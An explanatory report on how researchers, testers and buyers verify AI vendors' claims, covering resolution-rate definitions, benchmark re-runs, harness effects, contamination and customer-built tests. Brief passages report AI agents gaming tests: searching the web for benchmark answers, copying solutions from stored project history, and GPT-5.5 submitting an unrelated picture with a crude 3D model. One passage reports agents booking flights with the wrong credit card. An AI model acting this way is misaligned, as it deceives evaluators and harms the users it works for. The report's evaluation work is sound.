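# How Outsiders Check What Vendors Claim for AI and Robots

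## What vendors claim and what it takes to check it

Companies that sell AI software and robots advertise them with figures such as the share of customers' questions a chatbot settles, the hours a writing assistant saves, or the parcels a robot sorts in an hour. The seller usually produces these figures itself, using its own data and definitions. Independent verification means checking whether they are accurate. Academic researchers, test laboratories and government agencies do this, as do customers who try a product on their own work before paying for it in full. Some repeat a test the vendor has published, others run experiments in real workplaces, and a few disputes end in court.

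Vendors make two sorts of claim. A capability claim states that a system can do a given task to a given standard. A productivity claim states that using the system yields more output, or the same output for less time or money. An invented sales line contains one of each: "Our agent resolves 70% of tickets and saves 40% of staff time." (An agent is an AI system that acts with little supervision, and a ticket is a customer's request for help.)

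The share of tickets an agent resolves can differ from the share of staff time it saves. Suppose staff receive 1,000 tickets: 700 simple ones that take 4 minutes each and 300 hard ones that take 14 minutes each, for a total of 7,000 minutes. An agent that resolves all the simple tickets and none of the hard ones resolves 70% of tickets but saves 2,800 minutes, or 40% of staff time. If staff then spend a minute checking each of the agent's 700 answers, the saving falls to 30%, while the resolution rate stays at 70%.

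Capability is also harder to observe than a percentage score makes it seem. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a philosophical definition: a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". The paper distinguishes this from performance, which is the success a tester actually sees. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2025) argue that people present scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, as direct measurements of capability, when they are inferences that depend on assumptions about what being capable means. A checker therefore needs those assumptions in writing.

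### The parts of a testable claim

A claim is ready for testing when it states the task, the cases covered, the conditions, the measure of success, the comparator (what the system is compared with, such as the same work done without it), the human help allowed, and the product version and date. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which nine countries and the European Union support, similarly tells outside evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they start, list what they exclude, and test under conditions close to real use.

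Advertised figures often lack most of the information needed to check them. On 10 September 2026, Salesforce (2026) announced that it had completed its purchase of Fin, a customer-service agent from the company formerly called Intercom, and credited the agent with an average resolution rate of 76%. In the announcement, Salesforce did not define a resolution, give a baseline for comparison, or say which conversations the average covered.

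Sher's help page, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, explains that a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more. A frustrated customer who gives up therefore counts as a success, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Fin takes the resolution off the bill. Other vendors also have to classify customers who leave without saying whether they were helped. Microsoft's *Measuring copilot outcomes* has a category of implied success, and Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* separates "contained" resolutions from "verified" ones.

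A buyer's small check shows how much the measure matters. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's user forum, bosbeest (2025) reviewed four weeks of tickets. Fin had taken part in 40 and marked 16 as resolved, a rate of 40%. The buyer read those 16 and judged that Fin had not solved 9 of them. That leaves 7 out of 40, or 17.5% (the post gives 12.5%, which does not match its own counts).

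The choice of which cases to count can change a rate just as much. Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* describes an imaginary company with 1,000 conversations in a month, of which Fin resolved 250. Fin was active in 750, but in 250 of those it never had the chance to answer, for instance because the company's rules sent the topic straight to staff. The same 250 resolutions are 25% of all conversations, 33% of those where Fin was active, and 50% of those it could have answered. In June 2026 Intercom switched its "resolution rate" from the 33% method to the 50% method. The change is defensible, because an agent can't reasonably be said to fail at a question it never received, but a buyer planning staff numbers needs the 25% figure. The switch doesn't explain the advertised 76%, which already appeared in Intercom's *You need more than a support chatbot, you need Fin AI Agent* in May.

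The figure can also include work that people helped with. Dawn P states in *Fin AI Agent Automation Rate* that a conversation can still count as Fin's resolution when a staff member approves Fin's draft or supplies the answer for Fin to send. Someone who reads "automation rate" as the share of work that needs no people will overestimate the saving.

Conditions and dates matter because products and workplaces change. An older page, Anthropic's *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates*, gives Fin's average as 51%, so a buyer who sees either average without a date cannot tell which version of Fin it describes. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that a provider's evidence of general capability does not show whether a customer's workflow preserves the test conditions. The provider should supply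 evidence of what the system can do, and the organisation deploying it has to justify applying that evidence to its own workplace.

With all this in place, the invented sales line might become:

> Between 1 March and 30 April 2027, version 4.2 of the agent will receive a random 90% of the English-language tickets that arrive by chat or email. It will have access to the buyer's help articles and order records, and will answer questions, issue refunds and change orders. In at least 70% of its tickets, it will solve the customer's problem without staff writing, approving or correcting a reply. Two reviewers who don't work for the vendor will judge this from a random sample of 500 of these tickets, and a ticket fails if the customer returns with the same problem within seven days. Staff will handle the remaining 10% of tickets without the agent. They will spend at least 40% fewer paid minutes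 per ticket on the agent's group than on this one, including the time they spend checking and maintaining the agent.

It would make a poor advertisement. The sales line left all of the following open:

| Part of the claim | What the sales line leaves open |
|---|---|
| Task | Whether the agent only answers questions or also issues refunds and changes orders |
| Cases covered | All tickets, or only those the agent had the chance to answer; which languages and channels |
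| Conditions | Which articles and records the agent can use |
| Measure of success | Whether a customer who gives up counts as resolved, and who decides |
| Comparator | 40% less time than last year, than with an older chatbot, or than staff working alone |
| Human help | Whether staff approve or correct replies, and whether that time counts |
| Version and date | Which release the vendor measured, and when |

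The buyer should choose the numbers in the restated claim before anyone sees a result. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends setting standards of evidence before testing where feasible. It also says that no single accuracy threshold suits every use, because the threshold depends on how bad the errors are, whom they affect and whether anyone can reverse them.

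### Who does the checking

Standards bodies sort checks by who performs them. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines a first-party check as one by the organisation that provides the product. A check by a consultant who works on the vendor's behalf and under its control is also first-party. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, typically the buyer. The vocabulary includes consumer groups and consumer-protection regulators in this category because they represent users, though most people would call them independent. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. A stricter sense of "third party", more useful for checking a vendor's claims, also requires that the tester gain nothing from the result.

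These labels are coarse. The same standard defines independence as freedom from another's control and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, and a tester can be formally independent without being very impartial. It is more useful to ask who pays, who picks the test and the tester, and who may publish.

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year field experiment there and found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. When the researchers changed the arrangement so that auditors had reason to report accurately, false reports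 of compliance fell sharply, and the plants then cut their pollution. The size of the effect should not be assumed to hold for AI. But the Gujarat auditors misreported emissions even though they were called third parties, and they were not third parties in the stricter sense, because the plants they judged chose and paid them.

A vendor can control a test without paying for it, by supplying easy test cases. Fin's sales guide *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* warns buyers that early rates on easy queries do not represent performance across all conversations. It also advises them to read individual conversations that the vendor has classed as resolved, which is what the forum user did.

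The conditions outsiders notice least are those on what a tester may publish. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, the research organisation takes no payment for testing advanced AI models but accepts model access and usage credits from the companies. It marks each of its reports "Partnership" or "No company involvement". METR (2026) disclosed that it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. In return, METR got access that ordinary customers lack, including to the model's raw written reasoning. A tester with no ties to the company can publish freely but may see only the public product. Some contracts restrict publication even by ordinary customers. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* records such a ban in the terms of service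 of Luma AI, which sells image and video generation.

A reader of a test report should look for these three facts before looking at the score. Auditors use a more formal grading system, the assurance level, to show how much a conclusion relies on what the audited company says.

### Comparator, selection and chance

Even an honest, independent tester can get a wrong answer, often because of a poor point of comparison. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) looks at three makers of chip-design software that advertise AI speedups, one of them up to fifty times on a selected stage of the work. Wang concludes that nobody can defensibly compare the speedups, let alone multiply them together, because the vendors use different baselines, task boundaries and standards for finished work.

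Selection bias is error caused by measuring people or tasks that differ from those the claim is about. In advertising, it usually makes the product look better than it is. The Anthropic page has "up to 86%" in its title and the 51% average in its text. The 86% comes from the most favourable case, which few buyers will match.

It can also make the product look worse. METR (2026) ran an experiment, starting in August 2025, in which experienced programmers listed their upcoming tasks and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. By then, many programmers disliked working without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. AI probably helps most on the missing tasks, so METR thinks the speedup it measured is likely too low.

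Chance is the easiest of these errors to quantify. If a system succeeds on a proportion *p* of *n* independent cases, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A score of 70% on 500 cases has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many cases. A confidence interval is the range of true values compatible with a measured result, given chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the conventional 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. That interval is 66% to 74% here, and would be about 57% to 83% for the same score on 50 cases.

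The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but often they are not. Five hundred tickets about the same outage contain much less information than five hundred unrelated ones. Miller found that on one reading test, which asks many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

Readers also need to know what an interval estimates. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the larger universe of similar questions. Buyers nearly always want the second figure, which has a wider interval. No interval accounts for a bad definition, biased selection or contamination (the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data). The forum user's 40 tickets are far too few to establish Fin's long-run rate for that company, but the gap between 40%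 and 17.5% is not due to chance, because both figures describe the same tickets.

### What a time saving amounts to

Vendors and researchers report changes in task time in several ways that look alike. The safest common unit is the speed factor, which is the time a task takes without the tool divided by the time it takes with it. In METR's first experiment, on AI tools of early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, a speed factor of 1/1.19, or 0.84. For programmers from that group who returned for the later experiment, METR reports a "speedup of -18%", which means that tasks took 18% less time with AI, a factor of 1/0.82, or 1.22. The confidence interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more, or factors of 1.61 to 0.92, so the result is compatible with a large gain or a slight loss.

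Salespeople use "saves 40% of the time" and "40% faster" interchangeably, but the same conversion shows that they differ. Saving 40% of the time means a speed factor of 1.67, while 40% faster means a factor of 1.4, which saves only 29% of the time.

A saving on one task has to be scaled to the whole job. If the task takes up a share *f* of the working day and the tool saves a proportion *s* of that time, it saves *f* × *s* of the day. Support staff who spend 60% of their day on tickets, and save 40% of that time, save 24% of the day. Speedups need a different formula, Amdahl's law, which Wang applies to chip design. If a tool makes a share *f* of the work *k* times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*) times as fast. A twentyfold speedup on a fifth of the work makes the whole job 1.235 times as fast, and even an infinite speedup on that fifth would make it only 1.25 times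 as fast.

National surveys show that the time saved with generative AI is a much smaller share of all working hours than of the work done with it. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, American workers used generative AI in 6.3% of their working hours in the second quarter of 2026 and saved 2.2% of all hours. If the whole saving arose in the assisted work, that work took about a quarter less time than it would have otherwise. These savings are workers' own estimates. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming describe asking users how many more hours they would have needed without the tool, and they count non-users as saving no time. The average also depends on whether it includes non-users. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), working time fell by 3.8% among people who had used generative AI in the previous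 week and by 1.4% across all workers, and about half of the users had saved almost no time.

Multiplying by *f* also assumes that the rest of the job stays the same. *Queue & AI* (2026) questions this for workflows in which tasks arrive over time, compete for the same people's attention and sometimes come back for correction. It argues that in software, AI has sped up the writing of code and the delay has moved to checking it. The same could happen at a support desk. If the agent drafts a reply in seconds but two people must approve every draft, customers wait for those two people.

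## Re-running vendors' benchmark scores

AI developers publish benchmark scores when they release models. These scores are among the easiest vendor figures to check, because anyone with access to the model and the tasks can rerun the test. The new score often differs from the published one even when both were reported truthfully.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model released in September 2026, gives a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. Every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out, according to Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives the model two scores, 99.9% and 62.7%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

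### What goes into a score

The two scores differ mainly because of the test harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and limits a tester uses to run a model on a benchmark. ARC Prize's standard harness, used for every company's models, carries forward only the notes a model saves. The second harness, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for the model.

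ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computing the model spends on thinking before it acts. The costs are for the whole test, to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
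| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Raising the effort from low to max more than triples the score with the standard harness but barely changes it with the adapter. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons.

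The harness matters most when a model has to use tools over many steps. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, changing only the harness can shift scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It also cites the developer MiniMax, which reported gaining 23 percentage points on a customer-service test by using its own interface instead of the industry's usual one.

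Leaving out tasks can raise a score too. When OpenAI tested two models in 2025, it ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 334 of those 477 would score 70%, but it would score 67% on the full set if it failed the other 23.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. Suppose it has an even chance of solving a task on each attempt. With one attempt per task it scores about 50%, but if a task counts as solved when any of four attempts succeeds, it scores about 94% (1 − 0.5⁴). The second figure is useful to a programmer who can find the attempt that works, but not to a support desk, which can send a customer only one reply. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* explains that a developer can also run several agents in parallel and enter their consensus as a single attempt. That is a legitimate product feature if customers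 get it, though they will pay for all the agents.

The choice of grader can change a score as much as the harness does. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace human graders with an AI grader in a test made of freelance projects. The researchers tuned the AI grader until it passed about the same share of some earlier models' work as people did, 3.3%. It then passed 17.9% of the projects by a newer model, GPT-5.5, while people had passed 6.25%. For instance, GPT-5.5 had submitted a crude 3D model along with an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator and did not show the 3D model. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and the AI grader could not reliably operate the software.

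### Reporting the best of many

A developer that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the highest score will overstate it, even if every test is fair. Take ten versions that are equally good, each with a true success rate of 70%, and test each on 500 tasks. The standard error of each score is 2.05 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best score will average

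70 + 1.54 × 2.05 = 73.2%.

The extra 3 points come entirely from chance. With 27 versions, the gain is about 4 points, and on a test of only 50 tasks, ten versions are enough to add 10 points. The gain is smaller if the versions tend to pass and fail the same tasks, as closely related versions probably do.

An outsider who tests the winner on fresh tasks will get about 70% again. Re-running it on the same tasks is a weaker check, because the winner may have won because those tasks happened to suit it.

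*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by visitors' votes on pairs of anonymous answers. A handful of companies could test many versions privately and withdraw the scores they didn't want. Meta tested 27 private versions leading up to the release of Llama 4. Some were presumably better than others, and choosing the best one is ordinary product development. But luck also raises the published score, and readers can't estimate by how much unless they know how many versions were tested.

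The same paper also found that companies with more data from the leaderboard had an advantage because they could train on it. Even a limited amount of extra data brought relative gains of up to 112% on a test set built from similar questions. A model that learns what Arena's visitors like may rise on the leaderboard without becoming much better at anything else.

### Published scores against re-runs

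The best-known gap between a vendor's score and an outsider's involves OpenAI's o3 model. When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, it put the model's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at about 25%. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* that Epoch AI measured about 10% after the public release in April 2025.

Chance does not explain the 15-point gap, which is about four standard errors for tests of 180 and 290 problems. Epoch pointed out that the problem sets differed. According to BusinessGhana, ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, described the public o3 as a different model, tuned for chat and run with less computing power. A member of OpenAI's staff also said the released version was more optimised for speed and practical use. So the 25% may well have been accurate for the December system, but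 customers who read it in April were buying a different version.

FrontierMath also shows how a vendor can be closely involved in a test that others run. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledged that the organisation hadn't been clear enough about OpenAI's role. OpenAI commissioned and funded the benchmark's 300 core problems and owns the content, as Crouse's *OpenAI's o3* noted. OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems, of which Epoch AI keeps 20 as a held-out test set that the vendor has never seen. This guards against training on the answers, but with only 20 problems, even a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%. OpenAI's launch page lists a Tier 4 score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

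On simpler tests, outside re-runs roughly match vendors' scores. Epoch AI took one leading model, released between 2023 and 2025, from each of eight developers and compared its published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, with the score from Epoch's own runs. None of the eight differed significantly. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. The largest gap in a vendor's favour was for Llama 4 Maverick, with 69.8% published and 67% measured. These results leave little room for gross inflation, but the check could not have detected small exaggerations, since a gap for any one model had to reach roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's.

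There are exceptions even on GPQA. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a published score of 65%, but Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings but can't say which ones, because testers often don't report the prompt they used. GPQA has much less to configure than a test where the model edits files or plays games, because the model just reads a question and picks a letter.

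### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Even a careful re-run gives the wrong answer if the benchmark is broken. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of programming ability. Each task comes from a real bug report in a public software project. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and its solution has to pass hidden tests.

OpenAI released the 500-task SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after experts removed many bad tasks from an earlier set. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the bug report never mentioned. Others checked repairs to separate bugs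 that the description left out. The best published score was already 80.9%, but a model working only from the descriptions was unlikely to solve the flawed tasks, which numbered about 82, or 16% of the set.

OpenAI also found contamination from training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one task, it mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required and identified roughly the right version of the software for it. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could recite fixes or exact wording from some of them.

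The two faults make each other worse. A strict test fails a model that solves the problem in a different way, but passes one that has memorized the original repair and so uses the expected function name. The higher score may then go to the model that memorized more of the answers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice within months. By then, the top score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task that specified a single space where the hidden test required two.

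OpenAI had an interest in this verdict. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro in an independent index published by Artificial Analysis, against 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. But Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test in June because some models had copied the correct solution from the project's stored history, according to The Decoder. After Artificial Analysis switched to another test, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

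Testers have responded by keeping more tasks secret. This protects against contamination, but it also makes faulty tests harder to find. Outsiders could audit SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks because they could read them, but they have to trust whoever wrote a private set.

### Who re-runs the tests

Epoch AI runs its own tests with default model settings and an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a developer can give a model). It repeats most GPQA runs 16 times and publishes its code and, for most of these tests, full logs of the models' answers. Grants and donations pay for most of the work, but Epoch AI also lists paid projects for AI companies, including a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI and model evaluations for Google DeepMind. Its overall index combines its own results with scores from other leaderboards and, mainly for older benchmarks, from the models' developers.

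The company Artificial Analysis uses nine tests in its main index, with fixed weights and between one and five runs of each, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Since October 2026, 60% of the index has come from tests with private tasks or held-out answers, which Artificial Analysis (2026) describes as a first. The company sells data subscriptions at $417 a month per user and strategy advice to large organisations, according to its *Access the world's leading insights on AI*. Web Directions' *Artificial Analysis* recounts that the company's founders have described a "mystery shopper" policy meant to stop laboratories from manipulating the results. LMArena, which operates Chatbot Arena, has a closer tie to vendors. Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* reported that it evaluates models for paying customers such as OpenAI, Google,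 xAI and Microsoft.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a research project that runs agents through one shared harness and records what each run costs. Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. On one science test, OpenAI's small o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30% at about five times the price, a difference in cost that a table of scores alone would not show. The researchers also used AI to read the logs and found that some agents had searched the web for the benchmark's answers, and others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. In the same review, they found leaked answers in one of the agent programs they had used, so they threw those results out.

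These testers' results for GPT-6 Astra supported OpenAI's specific scores more than its superlatives. The launch page calls Astra the most intelligent model in the world and a leader in software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch's index put Astra first, with 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and that Astra set a record in mathematics. On software, it trailed Fable by 164 to 167. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the two equally on its coding index. Small leads like these depend on which tests an index includes and how it weights them, and they don't last. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis ranked a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, second to Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

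### Tests that resemble jobs

Some newer benchmarks use pieces of paid work as tasks, which brings them closer to the claims buyers care about. OpenAI built one, GDPval, in 2025. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote its tasks, such as producing reports and slide decks, and other professionals compared the models' work with a human's without knowing which was which. On 220 of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human 47.6% of the time, Gizmodo reported. OpenAI published this result even though a competitor's model came first, which counts in the test's favour. OpenAI has also acknowledged that the tasks leave out interactive work, according to BusinessGhana.

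The 47.6% figure is now old, and the later re-runs don't update it. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval with 1,890 points, on a scale that, like chess ratings, is based on comparing models with one another. This rating shows which model is ahead but not how often it matches a professional. Artificial Analysis dropped its version of GDPval from its main index in October.

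*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of a job. It tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, floor plans and 3D models. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three trained evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent met that standard in 2.5% of projects, a few weeks after GDPval reported 47.6%. Both tests used human graders, so most of the difference probably comes from the choice of tasks.

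Claude Fable 5 has the highest current score at 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Its score corresponds to 38 of 240 projects, for which the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 20%. The leaderboard does not give an interval. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explained that an earlier figure of 16.1% circulated because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects.

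Part of the rise from 2.5% comes from changes to the test setup rather than better models. At launch each project had a budget of $30. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was allowing $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because of its higher prices, and had added a second agent that criticises the first one's work until it accepts the work or the budget runs out. The researchers say this improves results but don't separate its effect from the effect of better models.

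The index's makers also have a stake in its results. The Center for AI Safety is a non-profit that warns of AI's risks. Its partner, Scale AI, runs the human grading and also publishes SWE-Bench Pro. Scale AI sells training data and testing to AI laboratories, so it has something to gain from a test that most models fail. The evaluators' 94.4% agreement with one another suggests that their grading is consistent, but 230 of the projects are private, so outsiders can't check the verdicts on them.

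Results from other outside tests in autumn 2026 differ just as widely. In *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), the best model scored 12% on specialist tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the top two models averaged 65% of the marks on tasks from Epoch's own office. None of these scores measures the share of jobs that AI can do.

### The case for the vendor's own set-up

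Vendors can fairly reply that a standard harness understates what a well-configured product can do. Users don't have to run GPT-6 Astra with its memory cut off between requests, and the set-up that scored 99.9% was also cheaper to run. The Center for AI Safety now largely agrees. It runs Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, with small changes, because people use them that way at work.

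A harness built for one model makes it hard to compare that model with others, and Epoch AI warns that a developer can keep adjusting the harness until the score on that particular test goes up. ARC Prize publishes both the standard score and the score from the vendor's own set-up, and labels each. The standard score is better evidence that one model beats another, unless each model is tested with its own best set-up. The vendor's set-up is the right one for testing what a product can do, provided that customers can buy it and the price appears next to the score. OpenAI's 25% for o3 appears to have failed the first condition, since the company released a different model from the one it had shown.

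## Tests that customers build from their own work

A company choosing an AI product usually has a better source of test questions than any public benchmark: its own past work. Those cases are seldom on the public web, so models are less likely to have trained on them, and they resemble the cases the product will have to handle. Candelon, Evgeniou and colleagues (2025), in *Stop chasing AI benchmarks*, advise managers to test on real customer queries and documents instead of choosing whichever model leads a leaderboard. They point to Salesforce, which built an internal benchmark from sales and service tasks. (Some of the companies they mention are clients of their employers.)

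### Building the test

Suppose a support desk wants to compare two AI agents on tickets drawn at random from the past six months. It has to keep the tickets that were badly written or took three people to settle, even if staff want to drop them, because customers will keep sending ones like them. If hard tickets are rare, the desk can draw extra ones and then weight the results by each type's share of real tickets. Say an agent passes 98% of 200 simple tickets and 60% of 200 hard ones. The plain average is 79%, but if 70% of real tickets are simple, the desk should expect the agent to pass 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 60 = 86.6% in use.

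The desk then removes the test tickets from everything the vendor or its product can see. Otherwise, an agent that searches old conversations could find the reply staff gave to a test ticket. Running the test also exposes the questions to the vendor, because they pass through its servers, so a buyer who plans to test again should draw twice as many tickets as it needs and save half for the next test.

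The marking scheme comes next, before either agent answers. It lists what an acceptable reply must contain and which errors fail a reply outright, such as a refund to the wrong customer. If graders write the scheme after reading the answers, they may fit it to the answers they liked.

Two graders mark each reply without knowing who or what wrote it. Including the replies that staff originally sent takes little extra work and lets the desk compare the agent with its staff. If both fail 30% of the tickets, the agent is no worse than the staff. A high failure rate among the staff replies can also show that the marking scheme is unreasonable.

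Raw agreement between graders can mislead because some of it is due to chance. Two graders who each pass 80% of replies would agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement on chance the graders achieve. If they actually agree on 90% of replies, kappa is (90 − 68)/(100 − 68) = 0.69. A low kappa often means that the marking scheme is vague. Grading practice tickets first lets the graders discover this while they can still rewrite the scheme.

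Finally, the desk records the product version and settings, asks the vendor not to change them during the test, and repeats the test after each update. Rerunning the old tickets shows whether the update broke anything, and the held-back tickets show whether an improvement extends to cases the vendor has not seen.

The buyer may also find its own mistakes. Candelon and colleagues describe a company whose reviewers traced many of a personnel chatbot's errors to flawed updates to the company's own data, so a better model would not have fixed them.

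Old tickets are better for testing work that ends in one reply or one document than for testing long conversations. In a long conversation, the agent may ask a question that staff never asked, and the archive won't contain the customer's answer.

### How many cases

The number of cases depends mainly on how small a difference the buyer needs to detect. For two systems with true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, tested on separate samples, each needs about

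*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

cases. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between equal systems to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting a real one.

| True success rates | Cases per system |
|---|---|
| 95% and 90% | about 430 |
| 90% and 80% | about 200 |
| 90% and 70% | about 60 |

Testing both systems on the same tickets halves the number of tickets to collect. It can also reduce the marking, because only tickets that one system passes and the other fails help show which is better. For example, if 7% of tickets are passed only by the 95% system and 2% only by the 90% system, about 280 shared tickets are enough to tell the systems apart.

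Candelon and colleagues recommend measuring performance across variations of the input, even if that takes hundreds of runs, because a slight change in wording can change a model's answer. But repeated runs of one ticket are not independent cases, so a buyer with a fixed number of runs can estimate the overall success rate better by adding tickets than by repeating them.

If an agent's true failure rate is *q*, the chance that it passes all *n* independent test cases is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a *q* of about 3/*n*, the highest failure rate compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence. An agent that makes no mistakes in 100 tickets could therefore still fail 3% of the time, or 30 times in a month of 1,000 tickets. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 tickets takes about 3,000 tickets without a failure. Few buyers can test that many, so for rare, expensive errors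 like a refund to the wrong account, limiting what the agent may do without approval is more practical.

### Law firms' shared test

Law firms have pooled their work to test products that many of them were considering. LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) describes the first Vals Legal AI Report, from the testing company Vals AI. The report compared products from four vendors with a control group of lawyers on seven tasks derived from large American law firms, including extracting facts from documents, marking up contracts and building chronologies. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* says the lawyers came from Cognia Law, an outside legal services provider.

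The AI products matched or beat the lawyers on many tasks and were much faster. The lawyers did better at multi-step research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings. They scored 70.1%, while Vecflow's Oliver, the only AI product entered in that task, scored 55.2% (Artificial Lawyer, *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025).

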